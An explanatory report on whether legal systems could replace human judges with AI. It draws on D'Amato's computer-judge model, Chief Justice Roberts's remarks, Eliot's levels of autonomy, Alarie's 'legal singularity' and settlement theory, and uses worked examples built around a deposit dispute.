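# Could a legal system do without human judges entirely?

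## What judges do and how the idea of replacing them arose

Adjudication means deciding a dispute by finding the facts, applying the law and issuing a binding result. Legal systems have almost always given this work to people, whether professional judges, lay magistrates or juries. For decades, it was mainly legal philosophers and a few lawyers interested in computers who asked whether machines could decide every case. The question has become practical because large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can read the parties' written arguments and draft a ruling that looks much like a judge's.

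Some judges already use AI in their work. According to *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026), Xavier Rodriguez, a US federal judge in Texas, uses it to build case timelines and draft rulings, and the Los Angeles County Superior Court is piloting an AI tool called Learned Hand. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of federal judges in late 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). Of the 502 judges they approached, 112 replied, and more than 60 per cent of those who replied had used generative AI in their judicial work, according to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026). Only 22.4 per cent used AI tools weekly or daily, according to Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026). Nearly four in five judges did not reply, and those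 curious about AI were probably more likely to reply, so the true shares may well be lower.

Helping a judge with drafting is far from replacing the judge. In *AI and the Judicial System*, a lecture by the Chief Justice of the Australian state of Victoria, Niall (2025) described a range from tools that support a judge to machines that take over the decision altogether. This report uses "AI judge" only for a system that itself produces the binding decision. In October 2026, the senior judges of England and Wales issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which commits them to using AI to "support but not replace" judicial decision-making.

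### The parts of a judge's work

Deciding a case involves several jobs, and a machine might be good at some and hopeless at others. A small dispute illustrates them all. A tenant moves out of a flat and asks for her $1,500 deposit back. The landlord keeps all of it because of a stain on the carpet, and she sues. Suppose the local statute gives a landlord 30 days to return a deposit or send a written list of deductions, allows deductions only for damage beyond ordinary wear and tear, and lets a court award the tenant up to twice the withheld sum if the landlord acted in bad faith.

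The judge has to find the facts. In a dispute over a stained carpet, for example, the tenant says the stain was there when she moved in and has an undated photograph, while the landlord swears that the carpet was new and produces a cleaner's invoice. Somebody has to decide whom to believe, and knowing the law doesn't settle that.

The judge must then find the relevant law: the statute as it stood when the tenancy ended, earlier decisions on what counts as ordinary wear, and perhaps a lease clause that has no effect because it conflicts with the statute. Next, the judge applies the law to the facts, deciding whether this stain, on a carpet of this age, after a tenancy of this length, goes beyond ordinary wear. Lawyers call this a mixed question of law and fact, and it is hard to assign to either category. In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, the American law professor Anthony D'Amato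 (1977) imagined a computer replacing the judge and met the same difficulty with negligence. He concluded that such questions could go either to the machine or to whoever finds the facts, depending on how much one wanted the machine to decide.

If the tenant wins, the judge still has to choose a remedy, which could be the full $1,500, part of it, or the full sum plus a penalty.

Most small-claims rulings affect only the parties. But suppose the landlord had texted his list of deductions, and the losing side appealed over whether a text message is "written". In common-law countries, where courts follow earlier decisions, the appeal court's answer would bind lower courts whenever the same question arose. The appeal judges would therefore be developing the law as well as applying it.

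The judge's signature makes the order binding. If the landlord ignores it, court officers can take the money from him. If a retired judge heard the same story over dinner and reached the same answer, the tenant could not use it to collect any money, because a judge's authority comes from the law that sets up the court. A machine could do everything else a judge does very well and still lack that authority until a legislature or the parties' own agreement supplied it.

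The importance of each part of a judge's work varies by court. D'Amato pointed out that small-claims cases typically depend on disputed facts rather than complicated law, and he thought no computer foreseeable at the time could tell true accounts of events from false ones. His machine would have taken its facts from a jury or some other fact-finder, which would leave it little to do in the deposit case.

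Courts that regulate their own judges' use of AI distinguish between these same parts of the work. In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge had used AI to write a judgment that cited nonexistent cases. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) describes how the province's courts responded. Under their joint guidelines, judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to do administrative work, and to locate information within a specified set of sources. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess credibility, reason about the law, determine the outcome or draft the reasons, so in the deposit case AI could do only some of the searching.

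Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* lists five qualities of good judging: accuracy about facts and law, fidelity to the law even when the judge dislikes the result, the absence of a personal stake, control over sympathies, and reasonable speed. One could test a machine for all five. Much of the dispute over AI judges is about whether the list leaves out something that only a person can bring.

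### Rules, standards, discretion and hard cases

How much judgment a case needs depends partly on how the lawmaker wrote the law. The 30-day limit is a rule. It fixes the result in advance, and anyone who knows the dates can apply it. "Ordinary wear and tear" is a standard, which leaves the result for someone to judge afterwards. Similarly, a speed limit of 60 km/h is a rule, while a duty to drive reasonably is a standard. Lawmakers often use standards when they cannot list every situation beforehand, such as every way a carpet might be stained.

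Discretion is a decision-maker's freedom to choose between results the law permits. Under the penalty of "up to twice" the deposit, for example, one judge might award $500 and another $2,000 on identical facts without either making a legal mistake. An appeal court would normally intervene only if the judge had abused that freedom.

In law, a hard case is one in which competent lawyers disagree about what the existing law requires. The text message is a hard case if the statute and the earlier decisions support both sides. A dispute over ten thousand invoices may be exhausting without being hard in this sense.

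Legal philosophers disagree about what judges do in hard cases. In D'Amato's summary of the debate, H.L.A. Hart, who wrote *The Concept of Law* (1961), held that valid rules bind judges but leave a fairly wide range of cases in which a judge may decide for either side. Ronald Dworkin and others tried to show that further norms already within the law dictate a result in many of those cases. If Dworkin is right, a good enough machine could find an answer even in the text-message case. On Hart's view there may be no answer to find, so it matters who makes the choice.

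### How a language model drafts a ruling

For most of the history of computing, programs that "decided" legal questions worked in one of two ways. The first was the rule-based system, in which people translate the law into explicit conditions. For example, a landlord might owe the full sum of a tenant's deposit if more than 30 days have passed and he has sent no list of deductions. TAXMAN, which Thorne McCarty described in 1977, applied this method to part of US tax law on corporate reorganisations and gave a yes or no answer. Such a system is exact and easy to inspect, but a person must first decide whether a stain is "ordinary wear" and enter the answer.

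Statistical prediction starts from past cases instead. Its builders record the facts of each case and who won, then fit an equation that links the two. For a new dispute, the equation gives a number, such as a 70 per cent chance that the tenant wins. D'Amato's imagined machine worked similarly, giving each case a score. The number comes without a legal argument and reflects what courts have done, including what they did badly.

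A language model does neither of these things directly. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), issued to judges in England and Wales, defines it as a model that learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, from enormous quantities of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people find useful. To obtain a ruling, a user supplies the claim, the defence, the evidence and usually the statute, and asks for a decision with reasons. The model generates the ruling piece by piece, each piece depending on everything before it, and many recent models write out lengthy working first. The model can produce a sensible paragraph on wear and tear without being programmed with a rule about carpets, because its training text contains many arguments about similar standards.

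The same process explains the false citations in Quebec. A reference to a case that never existed can be a very likely-looking string of words, an error usually called a hallucination. In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Daniel Ho of Stanford's RegLab says people mistakenly assume that a chatbot is a lookup engine for American English, and overlook how developers train and tune it to give a certain kind of output. Connecting a model to a legal database and checking every citation reduces the problem, but does not show that the reasons in the draft actually produced the result. People have raised the same doubt about human judges.

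In October 2025, the judiciary of England and Wales issued guidance advising against using AI for legal analysis because, in its view, the public chatbots of the time did not reason convincingly. Models have improved a good deal since. Under the guidance, however good the models are, judges are also personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name and must read the underlying documents themselves.

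### From the "law machine" to D'Amato's question

The idea of a machine that answers legal questions is nearly as old as the phrase "artificial intelligence". In 1958 Lucien Mehl, a French administrative lawyer, gave a paper on automation in the law at a symposium on the mechanisation of thought held at Teddington, near London. He distinguished a machine that would retrieve legal documents from a more ambitious one that would answer legal questions.

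Lawyers in the United States were meanwhile taking up jurimetrics, the study of legal problems by scientific methods. Lee Loevinger had written under that title in 1949. In *Jurimetrics*, a speech he gave as head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Loevinger (1961) said there was no basis for hoping that a machine would answer legal questions or even predict decisions reasonably well. He thought science offered lawyers tools, and that intellectual tools such as statistics were more valuable than the hardware. Others were willing to speculate further. *Jurimetrics* (1963), a special issue of Law and Contemporary Problems, covers topics from the computer as a research aid to the use of equations to analyse judicial decisions, and includes an essay by Joseph Spengler called "Machine-Made Justice".

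The best-known objection came from the programmer Joseph Weizenbaum. In the mid-1960s he had written DOCTOR, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements back into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He was appalled when some psychiatrists proposed to treat patients this way, several hundred an hour. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers had no human body and no fear of death, and that since nobody knew how to make them wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" leaves open what should happen if somebody learned how to make computers wise.

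D'Amato took up the argument a year later and applied it to courts. He thought Weizenbaum had ignored costs, because most people could not afford a therapist and their alternative to the machine was nothing. That reply applies only partly to courts, since the parties do not pay the judge, though they do pay lawyers and face delays. To get at the principle, D'Amato assumed that the law had become completely determinable and that a computer would eliminate human discretion in judging. He then asked what anyone would lose, and whether human judgment was "just a euphemism for arbitrariness, discretion, or bias". He did see drawbacks, including that the common law would stop developing and that a machine without empathy might produce bizarre results. As a practical step, he cautiously proposed that computers begin with preliminary matters such as jurisdiction and choice of law, and that a human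 supreme court remain as a safeguard.

### Chief Justice Roberts's prediction

By the end of 2023, a chatbot had passed law-school exams, and lawyers had filed briefs citing invented cases. John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, devoted most of his annual report on the federal courts to AI. According to Fortune (2024), he compared judging with tennis, where cameras have replaced line judges at many tournaments. Whether a ball touched the line is a question of fact, but legal decisions often involve gray areas that call for human judgment.

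Butterick's *Roberts on AI and the judiciary* reproduces the reasons Roberts gave, which concern different parts of a judge's job. A judge at sentencing weighs the sincerity of a defendant's statement, and a shaking hand or a broken glance may matter. Appeal judges often have to decide whether a lower court abused its discretion, or how the law should develop in a new area. Roberts thought AI could inform such decisions but not make them, because it is based largely on existing information. He also remarked that most people still trust humans more than machines to draw the right inferences from a defendant's manner. This point is about what people believe, and it could be true even if machines drew those inferences better.

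Butterick, a typographer and lawyer who is sceptical of AI in court, thought the tennis comparison strained, because engineers build line-calling systems to be factually correct and do not build language models that way. He worried more about unnoticed errors, and predicted that within three years a published decision would contain an AI-invented citation that every human check had missed. The Quebec judgment fits that description. A writer in The Nation (2024) replied to Roberts from the other side, arguing that people always say a machine will not replace them, a generation before it is ready to. The legal commentator David Lat, who accepts many of the doubts about AI judges, would have let one hear his own traffic ticket. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, he suggests testing AI judges in minor cases, with the parties' consent and perhaps an appeal to a human.

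Roberts was sure that judges were not about to become obsolete, but he predicted only that "human judges will be around for a while," and he set no date. He was equally confident that AI would significantly affect judicial work, especially in trial courts. How long human judges remain depends on which of his reasons holds up. Public trust can shift within a few years, but if the gray areas really do require a human being, his prediction has no time limit.

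## What it would mean for human judgment to approach or reach zero

Roberts predicted that human judges would be around for a while. His prediction would hold if every judge stayed in place or if only one remained, hearing one case a year. Anyone who forecasts the end of human judging, or rules it out, therefore has to choose how to measure it.

The quantity usually considered is the human share, meaning the fraction of judicial decisions that human judgment determines. This share could fall to zero, approach zero without ever reaching it (an asymptote), or stop falling at some level above zero (a floor). But at least five different quantities could fall as machines take over judging, and some could reach zero while others hardly change.

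### Five things to count

The most obvious measure of human judgment in a legal system is the share of cases that humans decide. If a country's courts handle a million civil cases a year and a machine decides 950,000 of them, humans decide 5 per cent.

The number of cases that humans decide determines how many judges a country needs, and it can stay the same while the human share of cases changes. D'Amato expected lawyers to type their own facts and the other side's into the computer before going to court, and to find that some opponents would lose on either version. Those opponents would have no reason to continue. If half of the 950,000 clear cases disappeared this way, humans would still decide 50,000 cases, but their share of the total would rise from 5 per cent to about 9.5 per cent.

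One can also measure human judgment by the share of steps in a case that people perform. In the deposit case, somebody has to find the facts, find the law, apply it, choose a remedy and sign the order, and a machine might do everything except sign. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) reports that AI in China's "smart courts" reviews case files, locates relevant laws and precedents, and drafts decisions in simple cases, but that no country's courts have yet replaced human judges with AI. If so, human judges still decide every case but do fewer of the steps themselves. The share of steps is an awkward measure, though, because it depends on how one divides the work and counts each step equally, even if finding the statute takes a minute and deciding whom to believe takes a day.

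Another measure is the share of decisions that a human actually determines. A judge who signs a machine's draft may have thought the case through and agreed, or may have given only nominal approval, and the signature looks the same either way. To tell the difference, researchers can compare what judges decide with and without a machine's advice, or with different advice in similar cases. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research of this kind and concludes that such tools have so far changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. Judges therefore seem to have kept control of most of those outcomes. But much of this research concerns tools that estimate a defendant's risk. A judge might find it easier to disregard a risk score than a complete, well-written ruling, so the finding may not hold for language models.

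Humans can keep the power to intervene even if they never use it. *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) lists ten degrees of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished for computers in general. At the fifth, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a human approves. At the sixth, the human has a limited time to veto it. At the seventh, the computer acts first and then informs the human, and at the tenth it ignores the human. A court could stay at the sixth degree for decades without anyone using the veto. The length of the veto period would also matter, since ten minutes would hardly be enough to review a forty-page ruling and decide whether to stop it.

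These quantities can differ widely, as two imaginary countries show. In one, a machine decides every deposit claim and either party may appeal to a human judge, but nobody ever does. Humans decide none of these claims, though they keep their full power to intervene. In the other country, a judge signs every ruling but would have signed the opposite ruling just as readily if the machine had drafted it. Humans there formally decide every case but have no influence on the outcomes. A law requiring a human judge in every case would greatly change the first country but would have no effect on the second.

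### D'Amato's model

D'Amato's 1977 paper contains an early and fairly exact model of a court with very little human judging. For the sake of argument, D'Amato assumes that the law is completely determinable and that a computer would eliminate human discretion in judging.

Law is completely determinable when someone has found an algorithm that covers every rule, principle and policy in the statutes, constitutions and precedents, so that existing law settles even the hardest case. D'Amato also required the computer to always give the same decision on the same facts, to rule out discretion. Without this condition, a programmer could make the computer choose at random or even imitate a judge's lapses of memory.

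To build the system, legal researchers would read the reported cases and enter perhaps fifty relevant facts from each, along with the name of the court and the winner. They would leave out irrelevant facts such as the parties' names. Otherwise the computer might detect that people whose names have a certain number of letters tend to win, and apply this as if it were law.

A win for the plaintiff would count as +1 and a win for the defendant as −1. The computer would use multiple regression, a statistical method for estimating how a result varies with many factors at once. For a new case, it would compare the facts with those of all earlier cases and produce a score, such as 0.476 or −0.77. A positive score means the plaintiff wins. A score near 1 means the law is almost entirely on her side, and a score near 0 means the precedents conflict and the statutes are ambiguous. D'Amato thought a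 score of exactly 0 was extremely unlikely, so the computer would nearly always produce a winner.

He nevertheless suggested that a higher court, staffed by humans, could review every case that scores within a narrow range, such as between −0.05 and 0.05. The parties would know this in advance. Programmers would then enter the higher court's decision into the computer, so that it would affect all future cases. If the tenant's claim about the carpet stain scores 0.62, she wins, and no judge looks at the law. If the dispute over whether a text message counts as "written" scores 0.03, it goes to the judges, and the computer uses their answer in later disputes about text messages.

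This review seems to conflict with the premise that existing law settles every case. On that premise, a score of 0.03 is as much a win for the tenant as a score of 0.9. D'Amato's reason for review was that the higher court might want to re-examine the precedents, which could mean changing the law as well as applying it. So even a complete body of law might leave work for human judges, if people want them to improve it. He noted that a legislature could also do this by passing a statute that would reprogram the computer.

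Humans still have roles elsewhere in the model. A jury or other fact-finder decides what happened, and the researchers decide which facts in the old cases were relevant, a task that D'Amato said called for trained legal discernment. He also had trouble with public policy, which courts sometimes invoke when they refuse to apply another state's law, and which he regarded as "a matter of weight, not a matter of fact". He proposed that the computer produce a second score showing how well the case fitted earlier statements of public policy. That score would be only a suggestion, and a reviewing court would make the final decision. He called this a "combination computer-judge system", though he thought the courts might eventually drop the second score if it caused more uncertainty than it was worth.

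D'Amato's proposal stopped well short of eliminating human judges. He thought there might be "fewer judges, fewer courts, fewer attorneys", and he expected people always to want a supreme court as a safeguard. He considered criminal trials the worst place to begin, partly because American juries sometimes acquit a defendant in defiance of the law, which his computer could never do. He thought parties would mainly consult the computer before trial and then fight over the facts, so it would decide few cases on their merits and be no more decisive than a set of law books. Although his premises remove human discretion over the law, his proposal still leaves people to decide the facts, the closest cases and, ultimately, policy.

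### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the courts handle a million cases a year and the scores are spread evenly from −1 to 1. The range for human review, which is the only figure here taken from D'Amato, runs from −0.05 to 0.05. It covers 5 per cent of the scale, so it would contain 50,000 cases a year.

Suppose also that each human ruling settles similar disputes, and that the share of cases needing a human therefore shrinks by 20 per cent a year. After *n* years the share is 5 per cent × 0.8ⁿ. This is above zero for every *n*, so the share approaches zero but never reaches it.

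If the total number of cases stays at a million, the expected number decided by humans falls below one after about 49 years, so some years would bring a case and others none. The expected total for all years from the 49th onwards is only four or five cases. There would be no point in employing a judge, even though the share of cases decided by humans never reaches zero.

New kinds of dispute would keep the human share from approaching zero. Suppose the share loses a fifth of its value each year to machines but gains 0.1 percentage points from new disputes. It then falls towards 0.5 per cent, or 5,000 cases a year, where the yearly loss equals the yearly gain. This floor depends on both rates. If machines absorbed old disputes at 10 per cent a year, it would be 1 per cent.

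If there are no new kinds of dispute and the total caseload grows by 25 per cent a year, the growth exactly offsets the fall in the human share (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Humans then decide 50,000 cases every year, even as their share approaches zero. The table shows the human share of cases under each assumption, with the number of cases in brackets.

| Year | Share shrinks by 20% a year | New disputes also add 0.1 points a year | Share shrinks by 20%, caseload grows by 25% |
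|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% (50,000) | 5% (50,000) | 5% (50,000) |
| 10 | 0.54% (5,369) | 0.98% (9,832) | 0.54% (50,000) |
| 20 | 0.058% (576) | 0.55% (5,519) | 0.058% (50,000) |
| 49 | 0.00009% (0.9) | 0.50% (5,001) | 0.00009% (50,000) |

Such growth could not last, because the courts would be handling about 56 billion cases a year by year 49. Ten years of it is easier to imagine, if machine rulings become so cheap that people start suing over losses they now ignore. The courts would then be handling 9.3 million cases a year, and human judges would be as busy as before, although their share of cases would have fallen by almost nine tenths.

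The assumption that scores are evenly spread is probably wrong too. If people drop the cases they are bound to lose, the scores of the disputes that reach a court will cluster around zero, and more than 5 per cent of those disputes will fall in the range for human review.

The steady shrinkage is also doubtful, for a reason D'Amato himself later gave. In *Legal Uncertainty* (1983), he argued that legal rules inexorably become more uncertain over time, in both meaning and application, because legal systems have biases that favour unravelling them. If he was right, the group of close cases would grow. Growth of 2 per cent a year would double the human share, from 5 to 10 per cent, in 35 years. But he was writing about legal systems run by people. The computer he proposed in 1977 would have frozen the precedents, so it might not unravel rules as people do.

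### Eliot's graph and his levels of autonomy

The AI researcher Lance Eliot, then a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, drew a graph in *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) that shows reliance on human judicial judgment starting high and falling over time towards zero without reaching it. Reliance on AI starts at zero, rises, and eventually overtakes reliance on human judgment.

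Eliot's graph keeps the line for human judgment off the horizontal axis because nobody knows whether human judgment would ever drop out completely, which he called "a classic open debate". He did not intend the line to predict an asymptote, and he warned that AI might never overtake human judgment. The vertical axis shows only "reliance", from low to high, so the line could represent any of the five quantities.

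Eliot's levels of autonomy are more precise. He adapted them from the levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars:

- Level 0: no automation, with legal work done by hand and mostly on paper.
- Level 1: simple assistance, such as word processing and online legal documents.
- Level 2: advanced assistance, such as searches in ordinary language and statistical prediction of cases.
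- Level 3: semi-autonomous systems that do some legal reasoning.
- Level 4: systems that reason without human help, but only in one area of law.
- Level 5: systems that do so in every area of law, at the level of human intelligence.
- Level 6: systems that exceed human legal reasoning.

In 2020 Eliot listed no existing system at Level 4 or above, and he took no position on whether anyone would ever build one. He also pointed out that lawyers have no agreed way of dividing the law into areas, so a developer could qualify for Level 4 by subdividing the law until one area was trivial to automate. A program that handled only deposit claims in which the landlord had missed the 30-day limit and both sides agreed on the dates might qualify, but it would be little evidence that the rest of housing law could be automated.

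The levels describe what the technology can do, and Eliot did not want people to lower the rating because a particular office chooses not to use it. A country could therefore have Level 5 systems and still give every case to a human judge. Its courts could also let an inadequate system decide cases. Higher levels may make it easier to remove human judges, but they do not measure how many have been removed. *AI Jurisprudence* addresses that question more closely by dividing judges' work into AI-assisted, AI-led and AI-automated tiers.

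### Where the main authors stand

People disagree about whether human judgment could reach zero partly because they count different things. Benjamin Alarie, a Canadian law professor, coined the term "legal singularity" for a future in which data and better methods of prediction remove practically all legal uncertainty. He later developed the idea in a book with Abdi Aidid. *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (Eliot, 2020) quotes his prediction that uncertainty about the law will become obsolete, although people may still dispute the facts. On this view, judgment about the law could reach zero while judgment about witnesses continued. Alarie also wrote that disputes over the legal significance of agreed facts would be "rare", which suggests that he meant zero for practical purposes. Eliot suspected that a stricter standard might be impossible to meet, since any remaining uncertainty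 would violate it.

Others mainly argue about what people should accept. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh would in principle accept an AI judge, even one that develops the law, if it regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing contests and was adequately protected against hacking. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (2025), Kieffaber imagines a new republic in which people write the laws and one machine replaces all the judges.

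On the opposite side, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it accurately predicted what a good human judge would decide, because its prediction would come from correlations with features such as syntax patterns in legal texts. Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, denies that AI and judicial decision-making are interchangeable. An association of European administrative judges declared in its Ljubljana Statement of May 2025 that AI should never replace human judges. Such objections would justify a floor on human judgment but would not by themselves stop a government from going below it.

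The table sorts these authors by the outcome that their arguments support or allow.

| Outcome | Author | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Can reach zero | Alarie, as quoted by Eliot | Legal uncertainty becomes obsolete, though disputes over facts may remain. |
| Can reach zero | Volokh | AI may decide cases and develop the law if it writes better opinions and is secure. |
| Can reach zero | Kieffaber | One machine replaces every judge, while human legislators remain. |
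| Approaches zero | Eliot | The human line falls without touching zero, because nobody knows whether it would. |
| Stops at a floor | D'Amato | Humans keep fact-finding, the closest cases and a supreme court. |
| Stops at a floor | Ebrahimi Afrouzi | An AI judge is undesirable even if its predictions are accurate. |
| Stops at a floor | Paar | AI cannot simply take the place of judicial decision-making. |

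Eliot is alone in the middle group, and he was leaving a question open. Anyone defending a true asymptote would have to explain why machines keep taking over part of the remaining work but never finish it. D'Amato's practice of feeding human rulings back into the computer could explain why they keep taking over more, provided that each ruling settles more disputes than it starts. It is harder to explain why they would never finish. The usual reasons for keeping human judges concern work that people must always do, such as deciding whom to believe. If that work stays proportional to the caseload, human judgment has a floor above zero, even if a very low one.

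## Whether law could be made so complete that no judgment is needed

The claim that a legal system will always need some human judges assumes that disputes will keep arising and that somebody will have to decide them. If people could always find out in advance how the law applied to them, most would have little reason to go to court, and the claim might fail. Alarie built his idea of the legal singularity on this possibility.

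### More data and better inference

Alarie (2016), in *The Path of the Law*, drew on Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge who wrote in 1897 that the future of legal study belonged to "the man of statistics". Alarie argued that this future was arriving because far more data had become available and machine learning had improved. Deakin and Markou (2020), in *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, quote the core of his argument, which is that over this century people will measure and record much more of what happens in the world, and new methods will find patterns in those records more accurately. Alarie expected these two trends to end in the legal singularity, and he thought sceptics would be right only until events "inevitably" proved them wrong. His argument did not depend on a machine with general human-level intelligence, though he did expect a legal system "beyond the complete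 understanding of any person".

The argument works best where uncertainty comes from ignorance. A tenant may not know how courts treat stains on six-year-old carpets, but she could find out from a model trained on ten thousand such rulings. More data cannot remove uncertainty that comes from judges deciding identical cases differently. If half the judges award a $500 penalty and half award $2,000 on the same facts, then even after a million rulings the best possible forecast is an even chance of either. Prediction alone does not choose between the two figures, so someone with authority would have to.

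### Functional completeness

Aidid and Alarie's 2023 book, *The Legal Singularity*, sets a more ambitious goal than forecasting, which they call functional completeness, meaning that practically any legal question has an immediate and just answer. Their slides for a talk, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Make Law Radically Better*, define the singularity as a future in which technology supports the law's "ongoing functional completeness". They expect the law to become far more detailed and complex but much easier to know, according to a University of Toronto article about the book, also titled *The Legal Singularity*. A taxpayer would ask a question and get an answer without reading the detailed law.

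Aidid and Alarie offer an example from tax to show that this is feasible. Under the economic substance doctrine in US federal tax law, a court can disregard a transaction that changes little except the tax bill. The doctrine is a standard, so the result is often arguable. According to *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026), a critique of their book, their models predict the outcomes with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

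How good that accuracy is depends on how often each side wins. If the government won 80 per cent of these cases, a model that always predicted a government win would be right 80 per cent of the time. But the disputes that reach a court are probably harder to predict than everyday tax questions, so the models might do better on those. Functional completeness also requires the answers to be just, and neither point shows that they are.

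Alarie told the university that the singularity is best seen as a continuing process of improvement rather than a final destination. He said the technology was not meant to replace legal professionals and would give judges more information for exercising their discretion. This is milder than his earlier prediction, quoted by Eliot, that legal uncertainty will become obsolete. On the later view, uncertainty about the law would approach zero without reaching it, and every judge could stay in office as it shrank.

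By 2026 Alarie had moved on from prediction to institutional design. The University of Toronto's *Benjamin Alarie* page still describes the singularity as a matter of degree, with law becoming "increasingly clear, predictable, and knowable in practice". His new book with Samuel Becher proposes replacing a centralised, one-size-fits-all legal system with a more responsive one, according to the University of Toronto's *Superjustice* page. On his own website, Alarie makes the stronger claim that if law becomes computable, institutions built around scarcity, delay and inconsistency "lose their reason for being". Courts seem to be among them, since they ration judges' time and keep people waiting. Alarie has a commercial interest in computable law, as he runs Blue J, a tax research company he co-founded in 2015 that serves more than 5,000 organisations.

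### Micro-directives

Anthony Niblett, another founder of Blue J, had already worked out with Anthony Casey how a legislature might use prediction to make law. A rule such as a fixed speed limit takes no account of fog, while a standard such as a duty to drive reasonably may not become clear until a court has ruled. *The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2015) proposed the micro-directive, which would be as clear as a rule and as adaptable as a standard. The legislature would enact a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands for every situation. When someone faced a choice, the system would send her the command that applied. The law could then adapt "without further legislative or judicial action".

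A speed limit shows how this might work. Suppose the legislature wants each driver's limit to minimise the combined cost of travel time and crashes, and values an hour of a driver's time at $30. A kilometre driven at *v* km/h then costs 30/*v* dollars in time. Assume that the expected cost of crashes per kilometre is *rv*³, where *r* depends on the driver, the road and the weather. The total, 30/*v* + *rv*³, is lowest when *v*⁴ = 10/*r*.

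Suppose this gives an experienced driver on a dry road a limit of 60 km/h. If rain doubles *r*, her limit falls to about 50 km/h. A new driver with worn tyres in the same rain might face four times the original risk, so his limit would be about 42 km/h. Each driver sees one number on the dashboard, which changes when the rain starts.

If the legislature gives the speed limits set by the system the force of law, no court has to decide whether 55 km/h was reasonable. If the car recorded 55 and the limit was 50, the driver broke the law. Disagreement between judges no longer matters either, and the system needs to predict crashes rather than judges' decisions. A driver could still argue that a sensor had mistaken spray from a lorry for rain, and somebody would have to decide whether she was right.

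### How the courts could empty

Neither proposal needs an AI judge. Courts would lose their work because people no longer brought them disputes. The argument for this needs four premises:

1. A model can accurately forecast the outcome of practically any dispute.
2. Both sides see the forecast and believe it.
3. People who know what a court would do comply beforehand or settle afterwards, because a trial would cost money and change nothing.
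4. The forecasts stay accurate even though courts issue very few new rulings.

If all four hold, the number of cases that humans decide falls towards zero, even if human judges hear every case that remains.

Economists and lawyers were studying the link between forecasts and settlement long before language models existed. Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* explains the best-known theory, which George Priest and Benjamin Klein proposed in 1984. In this theory, each dispute is a point on a line, placed by how far the defendant departed from what the law required. The plaintiff wins if the point is beyond a certain threshold. Both sides know the threshold, but each estimates the case's position with some error and turns that estimate into a probability that the plaintiff will win.

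The parties go to trial if the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate by more than a threshold. The threshold is the extra cost of a trial over a settlement, for both sides together, divided by the sum at stake. In the deposit case, suppose $1,500 is at stake, a trial costs each side $225 and settling is free. The threshold is then $450/$1,500, or 30 percentage points.

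Close cases are the most likely to produce a disagreement wide enough for a trial. If the tenant places her case exactly on the dividing point, she gives herself a 50 per cent chance of winning. If the landlord's estimate is one standard deviation more favourable to him, he gives her 16 per cent, and the gap of 34 points is wide enough for a trial. If she instead places her case two standard deviations on the losing side, an equal disagreement about the facts produces estimates of 2.2 and 0.1 per cent, a gap too small to justify a trial. The table adds two cases in which both sides rely on a shared forecast.

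| Situation | Tenant's chance, by her estimate | Tenant's chance, by the landlord's estimate | Least she accepts | Most he pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close case | 50% | 16% | $525 | $465 | Trial |
| Weak claim | 2.2% | 0.1% | Nothing | $227 | Settled or dropped |
| Shared forecast | 60% | 60% | $675 | $1,125 | Settled |
| Shared forecast, but a win is worth $5,000 to the tenants' union backing her | 60% | 60% | $2,775 | $1,125 | Trial |

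As the parties' forecasting errors shrink towards zero, so does the rate of trials. Better forecasts could therefore empty the courts more easily than Alarie's argument suggests, because the law would not have to be complete. If both parties give the tenant a 60 per cent chance of winning, the law is still far from complete, since the tenant would lose four times in ten, but they settle because they agree about the odds.

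Two sides that agree about the odds may still not settle. A union that wants a precedent, for example, may refuse any sum the landlord would offer. The theory also assumes that people always settle when some sum would suit both, which Klerman and Lee consider much less obvious than its other assumptions. Most later models assume that one side knows something the other does not, and a forecast of how courts rule will not reveal such facts, for example that the landlord's "new" carpet was eight years old.

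*Will Robot Judges Change Litigation and Settlement Outcomes?* (Casey and Niblett, 2020) considers algorithms that replicate prior cases, whether they assist judges or automate their decisions. On Priest and Klein's theory, much would depend on whether the parties can run the algorithm themselves. If they can, they learn the ruling before anyone sues, whereas they still have to guess if the court keeps the algorithm secret. Even a public algorithm would not end every dispute, because the parties may enter different facts. In a dispute over a stained carpet, a tenant might enter that the stain was there when she moved in and see a 90 per cent chance of winning, while her landlord enters that the carpet was new and sees a 20 per cent chance that she will win.

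The economist Joshua Gans considers parties who must pay for the forecast. If only the tenant buys one, she will show it to the landlord if it favours her and stay quiet otherwise, so he can infer the result from her silence. Both foresee this, and they settle without buying it. But if they start with different beliefs about the trial, Gans finds that they do buy the forecast, because nothing else would resolve their disagreement.

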